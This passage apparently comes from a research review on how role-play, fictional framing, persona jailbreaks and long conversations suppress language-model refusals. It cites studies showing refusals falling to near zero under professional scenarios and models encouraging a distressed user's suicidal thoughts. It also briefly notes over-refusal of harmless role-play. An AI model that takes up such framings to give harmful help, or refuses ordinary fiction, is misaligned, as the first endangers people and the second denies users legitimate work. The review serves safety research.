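rounded up to a whole number. The vectors $\mathbf{p}_i$ stand for the items in the conversation so far, and $T$ is a constant that depends on the network's design. If the numerator is negative, the model gives a bad answer at once. The formula needs $\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{b}$ to be larger than $\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{g}$, which means that each good answer pulls the model more strongly towards bad answers than towards further good ones. Otherwise, good answers can continue indefinitely.

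Johnson and Huo illustrate this with $\mathbf{g} = (0.8, 0)$, $\mathbf{b} = (0.9, 0.5)$ and a neutral question at $(0.4, -0.3)$. If $T = 1$ and the conversation contains the question twice, the formula gives $n^* = 2$. Adding two remarks at $(0.2, 0.2)$, which lean towards the bad answers, lowers $n^*$ to 1. Adding two remarks at $(-0.2, -0.2)$ instead makes the conversation just as long but raises $n^*$ to 4. A remark that leans neither way adds zero to the sum, so any amount of such filler leaves $n^*$ unchanged. Filler still dilutes attention in this model, but it weakens the pull towards good and bad answers equally.

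*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) tested a version of the formula on seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. For three loaded questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", the formula correctly predicted whether a bad answer would come immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 without two borderline cases. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) gives the second figure in its coverage of the version of the paper published in the journal *Patterns* that October.

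This is less impressive than it sounds. In the earlier test on six of the same models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13. Two of the models' answers also caused trouble because they contained a negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with the bad answer, so its vector resembles the bad answer's vector. More importantly for refusal, all seven models are plain text predictors without refusal training. Johnson and Huo accept that safety training could prevent tipping for particular subjects, but argue that it can't remove the underlying competition. They couldn't calculate the formula for closed commercial chatbots because the hidden states aren't public, so they compared it only with the general pattern of the chatbots' failures. Their follow-up, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), extends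 the theory across a model's layers and argues that random sampling can't be the general cause of tipping.

Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reports that the order of the prompts can change the answers. The sum in the formula above is the same in any order, so order can matter only because the model's own answers become part of the conversation. An early bad answer then affects everything after it.

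Johnson and Huo also tested whether length and other factors predicted undesirable content in real conversations. They analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from a Stanford collection of chats from 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The length of the conversation so far had an odds ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.17), where 1 means no association. The odds ratio was 4.73 for the share of earlier content that was undesirable and 2.70 for an undesirable user message just before the reply.

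Johnson and Huo go too far in arguing that this pattern rules out every rival explanation, including the simple one that conversations tend to stay on the same topic. A share and a yes-or-no variable are on different scales, so comparing the sizes of their odds ratios can't show which explanation is right. The near-zero result for length is more useful because it comes from long conversations with real users rather than from book text or scripted attacks, although most of the undesirable replies in this collection were not answers to requests that a model should have refused.

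## How roles and fictional scenes suppress refusal

Role framing can get past a refusal in a single message. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's model to play the detective in the novel's last chapter and say who did it. The model may write the scene and name the culprit, although it would refuse the same question asked plainly. The customer hasn't hidden the question, split it into clues or built up a friendly history.

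The scene gets an answer partly because it makes a name the likely next text, as an instruction to begin with "The culprit is" would. But this doesn't explain why refusal training doesn't prevent the answer. The model might fail to notice that the request is forbidden, notice and answer anyway, or treat the scene as a good reason to answer.

### Role-play as a trained ability

Developers can't simply forbid role-play and fiction. Another customer might ask for a new mystery in which the detective unmasks the killer. That scene is almost the same, but it doesn't give away the ending of an existing book, and a model that refused to write it would be little use to a novelist. Developers explicitly train some models to play assigned characters, as Chowdhury, Chang and Li note in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026). In Wei and colleagues' test, Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless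 role-play question, which shows the drawback of a blanket ban.

Safety training seems to make models worse at some fiction. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how faithfully models portray characters across the moral spectrum. The models played good characters well but villains consistently worse, and had the most trouble with traits such as deceit, manipulation and selfishness. A model's general conversational skill was a poor predictor of how well it played a villain. The paper recommends training that distinguishes harmful content from fictional villainy.

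A role does not always override a model's training when the two conflict. *RoleCDE* (2026) gave role-playing models dilemmas in which the character's values conflicted with ordinary morality. The models systematically chose the moral option, however hard the dilemma, though the size of the effect varied with the type of role. A role can also make a model safer. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that assigning DeepSeek-V3 a role reduced its unsafe outputs on a jailbreak benchmark from 81.4% to 3.6%. The danger must therefore come from particular roles or from the context around them.

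*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms of role framing. In role play, the model answers as a specific character. Benign context framing presents the request as part of something respectable, such as academic research or a controlled experiment. Fictional framing puts the request in a story, joke or imagined scene. People often combine these forms. Early persona jailbreaks, such as the widely copied "Do Anything Now" prompts, relied mainly on the character. By 2023, Shah and colleagues had described a way to produce persona jailbreaks at scale.

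### Matched requests with and without a role

Chowdhury, Chang and Li did the most detailed study of how these frames affect a model internally. They took 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and 400 from HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each with the same topic, grammatical form and requested format. In the bookshop example, "Name the murderer in this novel" might be paired with "Name the translator of this novel". They then put both versions into four professional scenarios that left the harmful request visible: an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a security exercise and a historical case study.

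The table shows how often four open models refused the harmful requests, in per cent. The figures for role framing are averages over the four scenarios.

| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, role framing | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, role framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.9 | 5.9 | 54.2 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7 | 4.2 | 41.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.5 | 5.7 | 49.5 | 4.8 |
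| Qwen3 14B | 99.4 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 0.0 |

Refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%. The historical scenario was the least effective at suppressing refusal, and three of the models still refused 13–21% of requests in it. Qwen3 never refused in any scenario.

Some of the refusal rates for plain requests are probably too low. For the first three models, a program detected refusals by matching typical phrases, and it probably missed many of Gemma's. When the researchers generated new replies to about half of the AdvBench requests and had a language model judge them, Gemma refused 98.8% of the plain requests and gave harmful help with only 0.5%. The true fall in refusals may therefore be larger than the table shows.

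The Llama and Qwen tests also changed the system message. Plain requests came with a short one telling the model to be a helpful assistant, while requests in scenarios had none. This difference could have affected refusals, but it can't be the main cause of the drop. Gemma had no system message in either condition, and its refusals fell too. When a later experiment kept the system messages the same throughout, the average refusal rate for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 still dropped from 78.0% to 4.4%.

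In that later experiment, the complete scenarios produced harmful help with 86–97% of AdvBench requests and 68–86% of HarmBench requests, depending on the model. The judge counted concrete, usable help as harmful even if the reply presented it as a simulation, so these figures should exclude replies that merely sounded sinister. But no independent human audit has established the judge's accuracy.

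### The harm signal at the request and at the reply

The researchers then measured how the model's hidden states differed between harmful and harmless requests, once over the words of the request and once over the template tokens that introduce the reply.

At each position they subtracted the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Call this difference $\mathbf{r}$ for plain requests and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ for the same requests inside a scenario. The projection score is

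$$\rho = \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta} \cdot \mathbf{r}}{\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{r}}$$

The researchers add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it can't be zero. A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong along its original direction as it was without the scenario, and 0 means that none of it remains along that direction.

Let $\mathbf{r}$ be $(3, 4)$ at both positions in the bookshop's model, so that $\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{r} = 25$. Inside the detective scene, the difference between asking for the murderer and asking for the translator might be $(1, 4)$ at the request. This gives a score of $(1 \times 3 + 4 \times 4)/25 = 0.76$, so most of the difference along $\mathbf{r}$ remains. Where the reply begins, the difference might be only $(1, 0)$, which gives a score of $3/25 = 0.12$, so the model's states for the two questions are nearly alike along $\mathbf{r}$.

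The real results are similar. For AdvBench requests that Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 refused when asked plainly but not within a scenario, the score in the last quarter of the layers was 0.75–0.80 at the request and only 0.09–0.14 at the start of the reply. When the models still refused within the scenario, the score at the start of the reply was higher, at 0.26–0.30. On HarmBench, the score was 0.79–0.85 at the request. At the start of the reply, it was 0.17–0.25 when the models stopped refusing and 0.35–0.40 when they still refused. Chowdhury and colleagues call the supposed link between the harm signal and refusal a "safety relay", and its weakening "safety-relay attenuation".

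The score at the request was about the same whether or not the model refused. In Llama, for instance, it was 0.80 when the model answered and 0.83 when it refused. If role framing worked by making the request look harmless, we would expect clearly lower scores for the requests that the model answered.

A low score can mean that the difference has become smaller, that it points in a different direction, or both. In the toy case, $(1, 0)$ has a fifth of the original length and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original, so its score is $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. In the three models, the difference at the reply shrank to 17–29% of its original length on AdvBench, and its cosine similarity with the original fell to 0.35–0.53. The shrinking tracked refusal better than the change of direction did. In all 20 comparisons the researchers could make, the shrinking was greater for requests that had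 lost their refusal, while the change of direction was greater for those requests in 13.

Part of this contrast follows from how language models are built. Instructions that come after the request can't change the states of the request's own words, only the states where the reply begins. Part of the high score at the request was therefore guaranteed, whatever the later wording, as the researchers acknowledge. They don't claim to have shown that a signal fails to travel from the request to the start of the reply.

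The low score at the reply is also less surprising given that Zhao and colleagues found that states at this point mostly group by whether the model is about to refuse. If a model is about to answer both the harmful request and its harmless counterpart, its states for the two should be similar there, whatever causes it to answer the harmful one. Much of the difference between 0.09–0.14 and 0.26–0.30 may therefore reflect the coming refusal.

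The groups also differed greatly in size. In the academic scenario, Llama still refused only 4 of 457 AdvBench requests. The gap persisted when the researchers excluded scenarios with fewer than 20 remaining refusals and measured both groups against a common reference, so it doesn't seem to depend on a few unusual cases. Qwen3 no longer refused any requests, so the researchers couldn't make the comparison for that model.

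The pattern extends to some other settings. In the scenarios, Qwen3 gave harmful help with 91.1% of AdvBench requests with reasoning on and 97.4% with it off, so reasoning alone gave little protection. The larger Llama 3.1 70B was more resistant. In the security exercise, its rate of harmful help rose from 2.5% to 34.2%, but it still refused 64.8% of the time. Among the requests it stopped refusing, the score was 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the reply. Automatically generated role-play prompts produced a similar gap in three small models.

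### Persona, scenario and instructions

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the persona is what suppresses refusal, as the word "role-play" suggests. They divided each wrapper (the text around the request) into three parts: the persona, the scenario, and the instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They then tested every combination, keeping the wording of each part fixed. The table gives average percentages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over both collections. The remaining replies were neither refusals nor harmful help.

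| Text around the request | Harmful help | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 |
| Instructions | 26.4 | 64.6 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9 | 40.3 |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8 | 23.7 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 |

The persona alone raised the rate of harmful help by less than 4 percentage points, and the scenario alone by just over 5. The complete wrapper produced harmful help 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 36% expected if the effects of its three parts added up.

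With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful help by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by a further 12.4. A plausible explanation is that the effect of each part depends on the others. An instruction to produce a detailed document has little justification without a setting that calls for one. If the prompt gives a setting but no task, the model can decline or write something harmless. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and each part was a particular passage of text, so a different persona might have a larger effect.

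The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 replies as uncertain, and it had counted 8,001 of those as harmful help. Even if every uncertain label were wrong in the direction least favourable to each effect, adding the scenario to the instructions would still increase harmful help by at least 10 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario would increase it by at least 18. Under the same assumption, the effect of adding the persona could disappear or reverse. Errors that one-sided are unlikely, but the evidence about the persona is clearly weaker.

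The table also shows why the refusal rate alone is an incomplete measure. Models refused about as often when given the persona and the scenario (23.6%) as when given the scenario and the instructions (23.7%), but harmful help was much less common with the persona and the scenario. Without instructions about what to write, the responses that weren't refusals were more often useless to an attacker.

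### Restoring refusal by editing hidden states

To find out whether the hidden states influence refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues edited them where the reply begins and left the prompt alone.

In the repair test, they added back what the scenario had removed, $\mathbf{r} - \boldsymbol{\delta}$. In the bookshop this is $(3, 4) - (1, 0) = (2, 4)$. With the best choice of layer and strength, Llama again refused every request it had stopped refusing, in all four scenarios. Gemma refused 92–100% of such AdvBench requests and Qwen2.5 refused 71–100%. The reverse edit, which removed the harm signal from plain requests, made the models stop refusing in up to 96.8% of cases.

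These figures are the best results of a search, and the researchers used the same requests to build the edit and to test it. The result can also depend heavily on the frame. In Qwen3, repair at the best layer raised AdvBench refusals by 99.2 points in the security exercise but by only 0.2 points in the military briefing. So there may be no single fault that one edit can fix.

In a further experiment, the researchers used different requests to build and test the edits, although most of the test requests had appeared in earlier parts of the study. In prompts with a scenario and instructions but no persona, they shifted the models' internal states towards the average for prompts without the scenario. Harmful help fell in all four models, by between 13.2 points (Qwen3) and 71.7 points (Gemma). Shifting the states towards the average for prompts without the instructions reduced it by 10.9 to 35.0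 points. When the prompt also contained a persona, the effects were less consistent, and some edits did nothing.

The edits that removed the scenario's effect also made the models refuse more of the requests' harmless counterparts. These refusals rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, which then refused about 89% of the harmless requests. Either the edit pushes the model towards refusing any request, or it makes the whole scenario look suspicious. Either way, it doesn't restore the model's judgement about which requests are harmful. The edits provide useful evidence that these states control refusal, but they would be a poor defence.

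In Llama, the researchers found a more selective edit, which replaced the output of three attention heads in one layer with their output from the same prompt without the scenario. Harmful help fell by 56.2 points, and refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4. The small rise in refusals is weak evidence that the edit was precise, because Llama was already handling the harmless requests badly. Before any edit, only 14.3% of its replies to them were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The judge classed 31.4% as harmful help. If those judgements are right, the text around the requests was enough to elicit harmful content, but the judge may have misclassified ordinary security advice.

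To find out what the three heads respond to, the researchers also compared scenarios that called for instructions to carry out an activity with scenarios that called for an analysis of it. On a small sample, Llama always refused the instruction scenarios and gave harmful help with 53–81% of the analysis scenarios. Copying the heads' output from the instruction scenarios into the analysis scenarios reduced harmful help by 44–59 percentage points, as if the heads carried the difference between doing and analysing. However, copying it between two wordings of the same "analysis" instruction also changed the rate, lowering it by 12.5 points in one case and raising it by 25.0 in another. The heads are therefore sensitive to phrasing in a way that doesn't cleanly match the distinction between doing and analysing.

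### Strengthening refusal and suppressing the persona

Bosco and Srinivasan tried strengthening the refusal signal in Falcon-Mamba, their non-transformer model, which should solve the problem if a role only weakens that signal. They used 200 harmful requests and a "Do Anything Now" role-play, which is a character jailbreak rather than a professional scenario. Besides the refusal direction, they found a persona direction, which is the change that the role-play text makes to the model's internal activity on a harmful request. The two directions had a cosine similarity of −0.30, so the role pushed somewhat against refusal but mostly changed that activity in other ways.

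| Change to the model's activity | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5 |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0 |
| Suppress the persona | 79.5 |
| Both | 17.5 |

Suppressing the persona by itself lowered the attack success rate by only 2 points, but once refusal was stronger, it lowered the rate by a further 20.5 points. The persona seems to matter mainly as an obstacle to refusing, so removing it helps only when something else makes the model more likely to refuse.

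In a version of the experiment that strengthened refusal at several layers, 169 of the 200 replies opened with a disclaimer, compared with 13 without the change. The attack still succeeded 30.0% of the time, and at least 28 replies moved from the disclaimer to "however" and then to the forbidden content. According to Bosco and Srinivasan, the model keeps picking up the character from the context as it writes, so strengthening refusal affects the opening more than what follows.

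This complicates the account of shallow alignment, in which a model that begins to refuse will usually continue. Most of these replies continued to refuse, but a role gives the model another way to continue after a disclaimer, because a character can object to a question and then answer it. The same strengthening was more effective against attacks without a character. It cut the success rate of fictional framing from 87.0% to 16.5%, and that of a prescribed opening from 98.0% to 5.0%.

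The two-direction result doesn't carry over well to other models. On Mistral 7B, strengthening refusal at several layers raised the role-play's success rate from 63.5% to 78.0%. In a separate test, making both changes lowered the rate from 86.0% to 51.0%. Against a stronger persona, both changes together cut the rate from 97.0% to 5.0%, while neither did much alone. The combination didn't work on the two other designs Bosco and Srinivasan tried, a recurrent model and a hybrid.

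The persona direction also differs between models. In the main hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, it points largely the same way as the refusal direction, with cosine similarities of 0.65 and 0.74. The role-play text therefore moved those states towards refusal, yet it got Mistral to comply most of the time. So "the role lowers the refusal signal" can't be a complete description for every model and every way of measuring that signal. The averaged direction in these models may partly reflect how dangerous the text looks, and an obvious jailbreak looks dangerous.

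### Three explanations

The evidence from these experiments is mostly against the simplest explanation, that the model doesn't recognise the harm. The harm signal at the request was about equally strong whether or not the model refused, which agrees with Chua and colleagues' result for persona framing. The request stayed in plain words in these experiments, but role framing can hide a request, for instance if the story gives everything an innocent name. The measurements also can't entirely rule out that the model failed to recognise the harm, because a difference between average states doesn't prove that the model uses the difference.

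Another explanation is that the model recognises the harm but doesn't act on it. The editing experiments support this, since changing the states at the start of the reply restored refusal without changing the prompt. Research on models' written reasoning also supports it, because a model is unlikely to have overlooked a danger it has just written down. Chowdhury and colleagues cite *Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study of role-play jailbreaks, as showing that a model can comply even when its reasoning acknowledges the safety risk. The small reasoning models in Kasu and colleagues' persuasion test sometimes did the same.

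Qin and colleagues describe the failure as moral disengagement, a term from psychology for how people set aside their own standards, for example by telling themselves that they are only following orders. A role provides many such excuses, and a model's training text contains many examples of people using them. But as with the foot-in-the-door effect, the human comparison may not explain the mechanism. A model may express a worry and then give the forbidden answer because characters in its training text do that, without setting aside any standard.

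The remaining possibility is that the model treats the request as legitimate in its context. Security analysts do write about attacks, and historians do describe crimes, so a detailed answer is sometimes right. All four of Chowdhury and colleagues' scenarios were professional settings of this kind. Llama also responded differently to carrying out an activity than to analysing it, which fits this explanation. If so, the model errs by letting the setting justify content that would be just as usable outside it. A fictional detective's speech spoils nothing if the mystery is invented, but it does if it reveals the ending of a real novel.

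This explanation does not easily account for crude personas. A "Do Anything Now" character gives the model no legitimate reason to answer, yet it succeeded against Falcon-Mamba 81.5% of the time. Professional scenarios and characters without rules may suppress refusal in different ways, though both are role-play.

For a request in plain words, failure to recognise harm is the weakest of the three explanations. The other two are much harder to tell apart because both predict a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal in the hidden states, whether the model detects harm and ignores it or detects harm and judges it acceptable in the setting. Zhao and colleagues' method could help to separate them. A researcher could put the request in a scenario and ask the model, in the same context, whether answering could cause harm and whether answering would be appropriate. If it said yes to both, it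 would be treating the setting as a justification. If it said that answering would be wrong and then answered anyway, its assessment would not be controlling its reply.

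## How a role holds and drifts over a long conversation

A professional scenario or an invented character can get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, sometimes in a single message. In a longer chat, a user who has asked the model to play a detective may talk to it for thirty turns without mentioning the role again. The model may stay in character, return to its usual manner or become some other character. Some researchers explain all of these outcomes by treating the usual manner as a role too. In their view, training selects the helpful assistant from the many characters a language model can write, and a conversation can displace it.

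### The assistant as a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed describing chatbots in terms of role-play. In one of their examples, a model playing twenty questions replies that it has thought of an object, though it has not chosen one. Its answers only have to be consistent with each other, so if the user regenerates the last reply, the model may reveal a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. Similarly, a model need not commit to one character when a chat begins, and each new line makes some characters more likely and others less.

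Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue more specifically that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that reply. For instance, training a model to slip insecure code into its answers can lead it to express a wish to harm people, but this doesn't happen if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. A programmer who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while one who writes insecure code on request is just following instructions. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a related effect, in which fine-tuning on stories about human characters can pass their traits on to the assistant.

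If this account is right, refusing is largely a habit of one character the model plays. The bookshop's assistant keeps endings secret. If something in the context makes the speaker more likely to be a detective in the last chapter, whose role is to reveal the ending, a refusal becomes less likely.

Some refusals don't seem to depend on the character, however. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, with no user or assistant in the text, and it changed the subject every time. Training may have made some content unlikely whoever is speaking, or the Assistant's preferences may affect other text as well. Another test supports the second explanation. The model had to complete a user's message saying it would get a task it usually prefers if a coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails. It wrote "heads" 88%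 of the time and "tails" 1%.

Computer-optimised strings are harder for the theory to explain, because it is not obvious why gibberish would make a character more willing to help. Marks and colleagues suggest that such strings make the model simulate the Assistant badly. That may be true, but the theory is difficult to refute if awkward results can be attributed to bad simulation. They are also unsure how complete their account is. For example, training might create a separate mechanism that selects which character speaks, in which case we couldn't predict when the model would stop playing the Assistant even if we fully understood that character.

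The Assistant may not be a well-defined character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that developers left the character underspecified, so models fill it in from varied patterns in their training data.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) published a way to measure how far a model is from its default character. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, they wrote five sets of instructions and had each model answer 240 questions under each set, giving 1,200 replies per role. They collected another 1,200 replies from each model as itself.

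They used a judging model to remove replies that didn't express the role, then averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the remaining replies. The axis is the average for the default replies minus the average for the roles that the model had fully adopted, so replies that score higher along it are closer to the default. Arditi and colleagues had also subtracted one average from another to find the refusal direction.

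This direction closely matches the one along which Lu and colleagues found that the role vectors varied most. That direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default assistant was almost at the consultant end.

Part of the axis seems to come from pretraining. When researchers pushed the hidden states of base Gemma and Llama models towards the assistant end, the speaker in the generated text was more often described as a therapist or consultant and less often as someone with a religious purpose. *Many Are My Names* (2026) suggests that a model distinguishes its assistant from role-play characters partly through the same mechanisms that distinguish the assistant from stories. Both results fit the idea that later training selects a character from what the model learned in pretraining.

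The axis measures how far a model is from its default character but doesn't identify which other character has taken over. For individual traits, such as malice and flattery, researchers use persona vectors, which Anthropic describes as patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, training, system messages and examples in the context can all move a model along the same vectors.

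### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues tested how models behave without an assigned role. They gave the models no system message and had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like support and the philosophy of AI.

The models drifted slightly during coding and writing help but stayed in the assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users, none of whom was attempting a jailbreak.

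Requests for checklists, edits, technical explanations and practical instructions kept the models near the assistant end. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed the models to describe their own experience, or asked for writing in a particular voice moved them away from it. Writing help can therefore have either effect, depending on whether the user wants a paragraph tightened or rewritten in the voice of a bitter old sailor.

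### Distance from the default and harmful replies

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. They combined 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful questions. The further a model was from the assistant end after the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful reply in the second, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring these figures suggests that position accounts for about 15–27% of the variation in harmful replies between first turns.

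Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. Further away, how often they did so also depended on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave harmful replies more often.

The researchers produced all of these positions by assigning roles, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that reaches the same position slowly in a conversation about someone's troubles. The study's evidence on slow drift consists of individual cases, some of which ended with a model encouraging a distressed user's isolation or suicidal thoughts.

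### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep the models near their default by setting a minimum score along the axis, a method they call activation capping. If $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ is the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the minimum, the method changes a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ to

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \min(\hat{\mathbf{a}} \cdot \mathbf{h} - \tau,\ 0)\,\hat{\mathbf{a}}$$

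Suppose $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the minimum is 4. The state $(2, 1)$ scores 2.2, which is 1.8 below the minimum. The method therefore adds $1.8 \times (0.8, 0.6)$ and gets $(3.44, 2.08)$, which scores 4. It leaves a state unchanged if the state scores 4 or more.

They tested this on jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. Without intervention, these succeeded 65.3–88.5% of the time, while the same questions without a persona got harmful replies 0.5–4.5% of the time. Capping activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

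The researchers chose these settings after comparing many on the same tests, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new tests. Even after a 60% reduction, an attack that had worked 80% of the time would still work 32% of the time.

When the researchers pushed the models towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, harmful replies fell considerably, but refusals rose only slightly and only in some models. Usually the model still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer, so the Assistant Axis is not the same as the refusal direction.

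### How a role carries itself forward

A user who assigns a role once may not need to repeat it, because each reply in character stays in the context as another example of the role. By the eleventh turn, the context for the bookshop's model contains ten replies in the detective's voice as well as the original request to play the part.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such a transcript can strongly affect a model's hidden states. They trained a classifier on the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B to tell true yes-or-no answers from false ones. In some training prompts, they told Gemma to answer everything backwards, so that the classifier wouldn't simply learn which answer Gemma was about to give. They then gave Gemma a conversation in which a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras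 and eventually calls itself a god.

After a few turns, the classifier associated Gemma's hidden states for false answers about chakras with true answers. Gemma's accuracy on these questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, but its accuracy on general facts only fell from 99.0% to 95.0%. The researchers had another model write the conversation, including Gemma's turns. In a separate test about machine consciousness, a conversation that Gemma helped write had much the same effect as one it hadn't helped write.

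Science-fiction stories in the context changed the hidden states much less, even though the assistant had supposedly written them. Speaking as a character seems to matter more than telling a story about one. When two copies of a model argued in the transcript over whether they were conscious, the states switched depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in what the model believes. They studied only a few conversations and measured truth rather than refusal. Still, a role that can reverse a model's answers about facts could plausibly affect its refusals too.

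*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* tested how an assigned role and the conversation history affected attacks on Llama 3 8B. Removing the role lowered the attack success rate by 17.8 percentage points, somewhat less than removing the history did. But the attack included the role in every message, so we can't tell whether the model's own replies would have sustained the role.

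Roles can also fade over a long conversation. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed assigned personas for 100 turns. Sarcastic personas became less hostile, especially in the DeepSeek and GPT models, and cold ones became warmer in all three models tested. Both moved towards each model's default style, which suggests that something counteracts any reinforcement from replying in character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews similar findings and mentions declining attention to the system message and a trained tendency to give agreeable replies as possible causes.

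A model's return towards its default persona can restore refusals. In one of Lu and colleagues' cases, the user began by telling Qwen3 32B to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. The model immediately moved far from the assistant end and consistently answered unethical questions. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while requests for ordinary explanations brought it back. After it returned to the assistant's range, it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. A role may last only as long as the user's messages fit it.

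### Gradual drift or a sudden switch

The broker appeared in a single turn, much like the early jump in the history tests, but in the therapy-like conversations the models' average position moved over many turns. An average can look gradual even if every conversation changes suddenly. Suppose each conversation has a 10% chance per turn of switching permanently from refusal to compliance. The share of conversations still refusing would fall smoothly, to 90% after one turn, 59% after five, and 35% after ten.

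This complicates the results of Salmani and Lewis (2026). *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* tested GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 26B on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a persistent user. Depending on the model and request, 85–100% of first replies were safe, falling to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the fifty-first.

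These conversations weren't designed around a role, so refusal can decline substantially without one. Later in the conversations, the safety classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe, but the replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the conversation history affected the replies, although a mild message such as "go on" may still refer to the original request. It is unclear from the averages whether each conversation deteriorated gradually or broke down at some point and stayed that way.

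Lu and colleagues have some evidence against the idea that drift accumulates slowly. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If each message nudged the model a little from its current position, we would expect the message to predict the movement better. The position seems to depend largely on the latest message rather than on where the model was before. However, the latest message also reflects everything said before it, so some of its apparent effect may come from the earlier conversation.

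For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long coding sessions from real users. At various points they asked an unrelated question in a copy of the conversation, so that it couldn't affect the session itself. Models expressed personal preferences, such as a favourite programming language, more often after real coding work than after meaningless filler of the same length. This change was present at the first checkpoint and weakened slightly afterwards. Shuffled text or text from an unrelated session produced a similar change, which is evidence against the explanation that it builds up slowly from one particular history.

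The size of the change depended heavily on which of the five judging models scored it, and the judges disagreed on its direction. The size also varied between the models tested. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed a lot and GPT-6 hardly at all. None of these tests measured refusals, so a model that names a favourite programming language may still decline to help with a weapon.

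The same copying method could distinguish drift from a switch if researchers used it to ask harmful questions after every turn. Within a single conversation, the refusal rate would fall from one stable level to another within a turn or so in a switch, but gradually in a drift. Researchers could also assign the same role at turn 1 in some conversations and at turn 20 in others. If the assignment has the larger effect, refusals should drop immediately in both cases and then stay level. If the replies in character matter more, refusals should keep falling as those replies accumulate.

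### Companion models over several turns

Companion chatbots play a friend or partner from the start. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in such roles across 1,300 settings, each with a simulated user who pressed for one kind of harmful behaviour. The share of dialogues with at least one unsafe reply rose from 9.8% with one turn to 19.7% with three, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. Between one and seven turns, the rate rose from 1.2% to 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 23.0% to 57.9% for Qwen3 32B.

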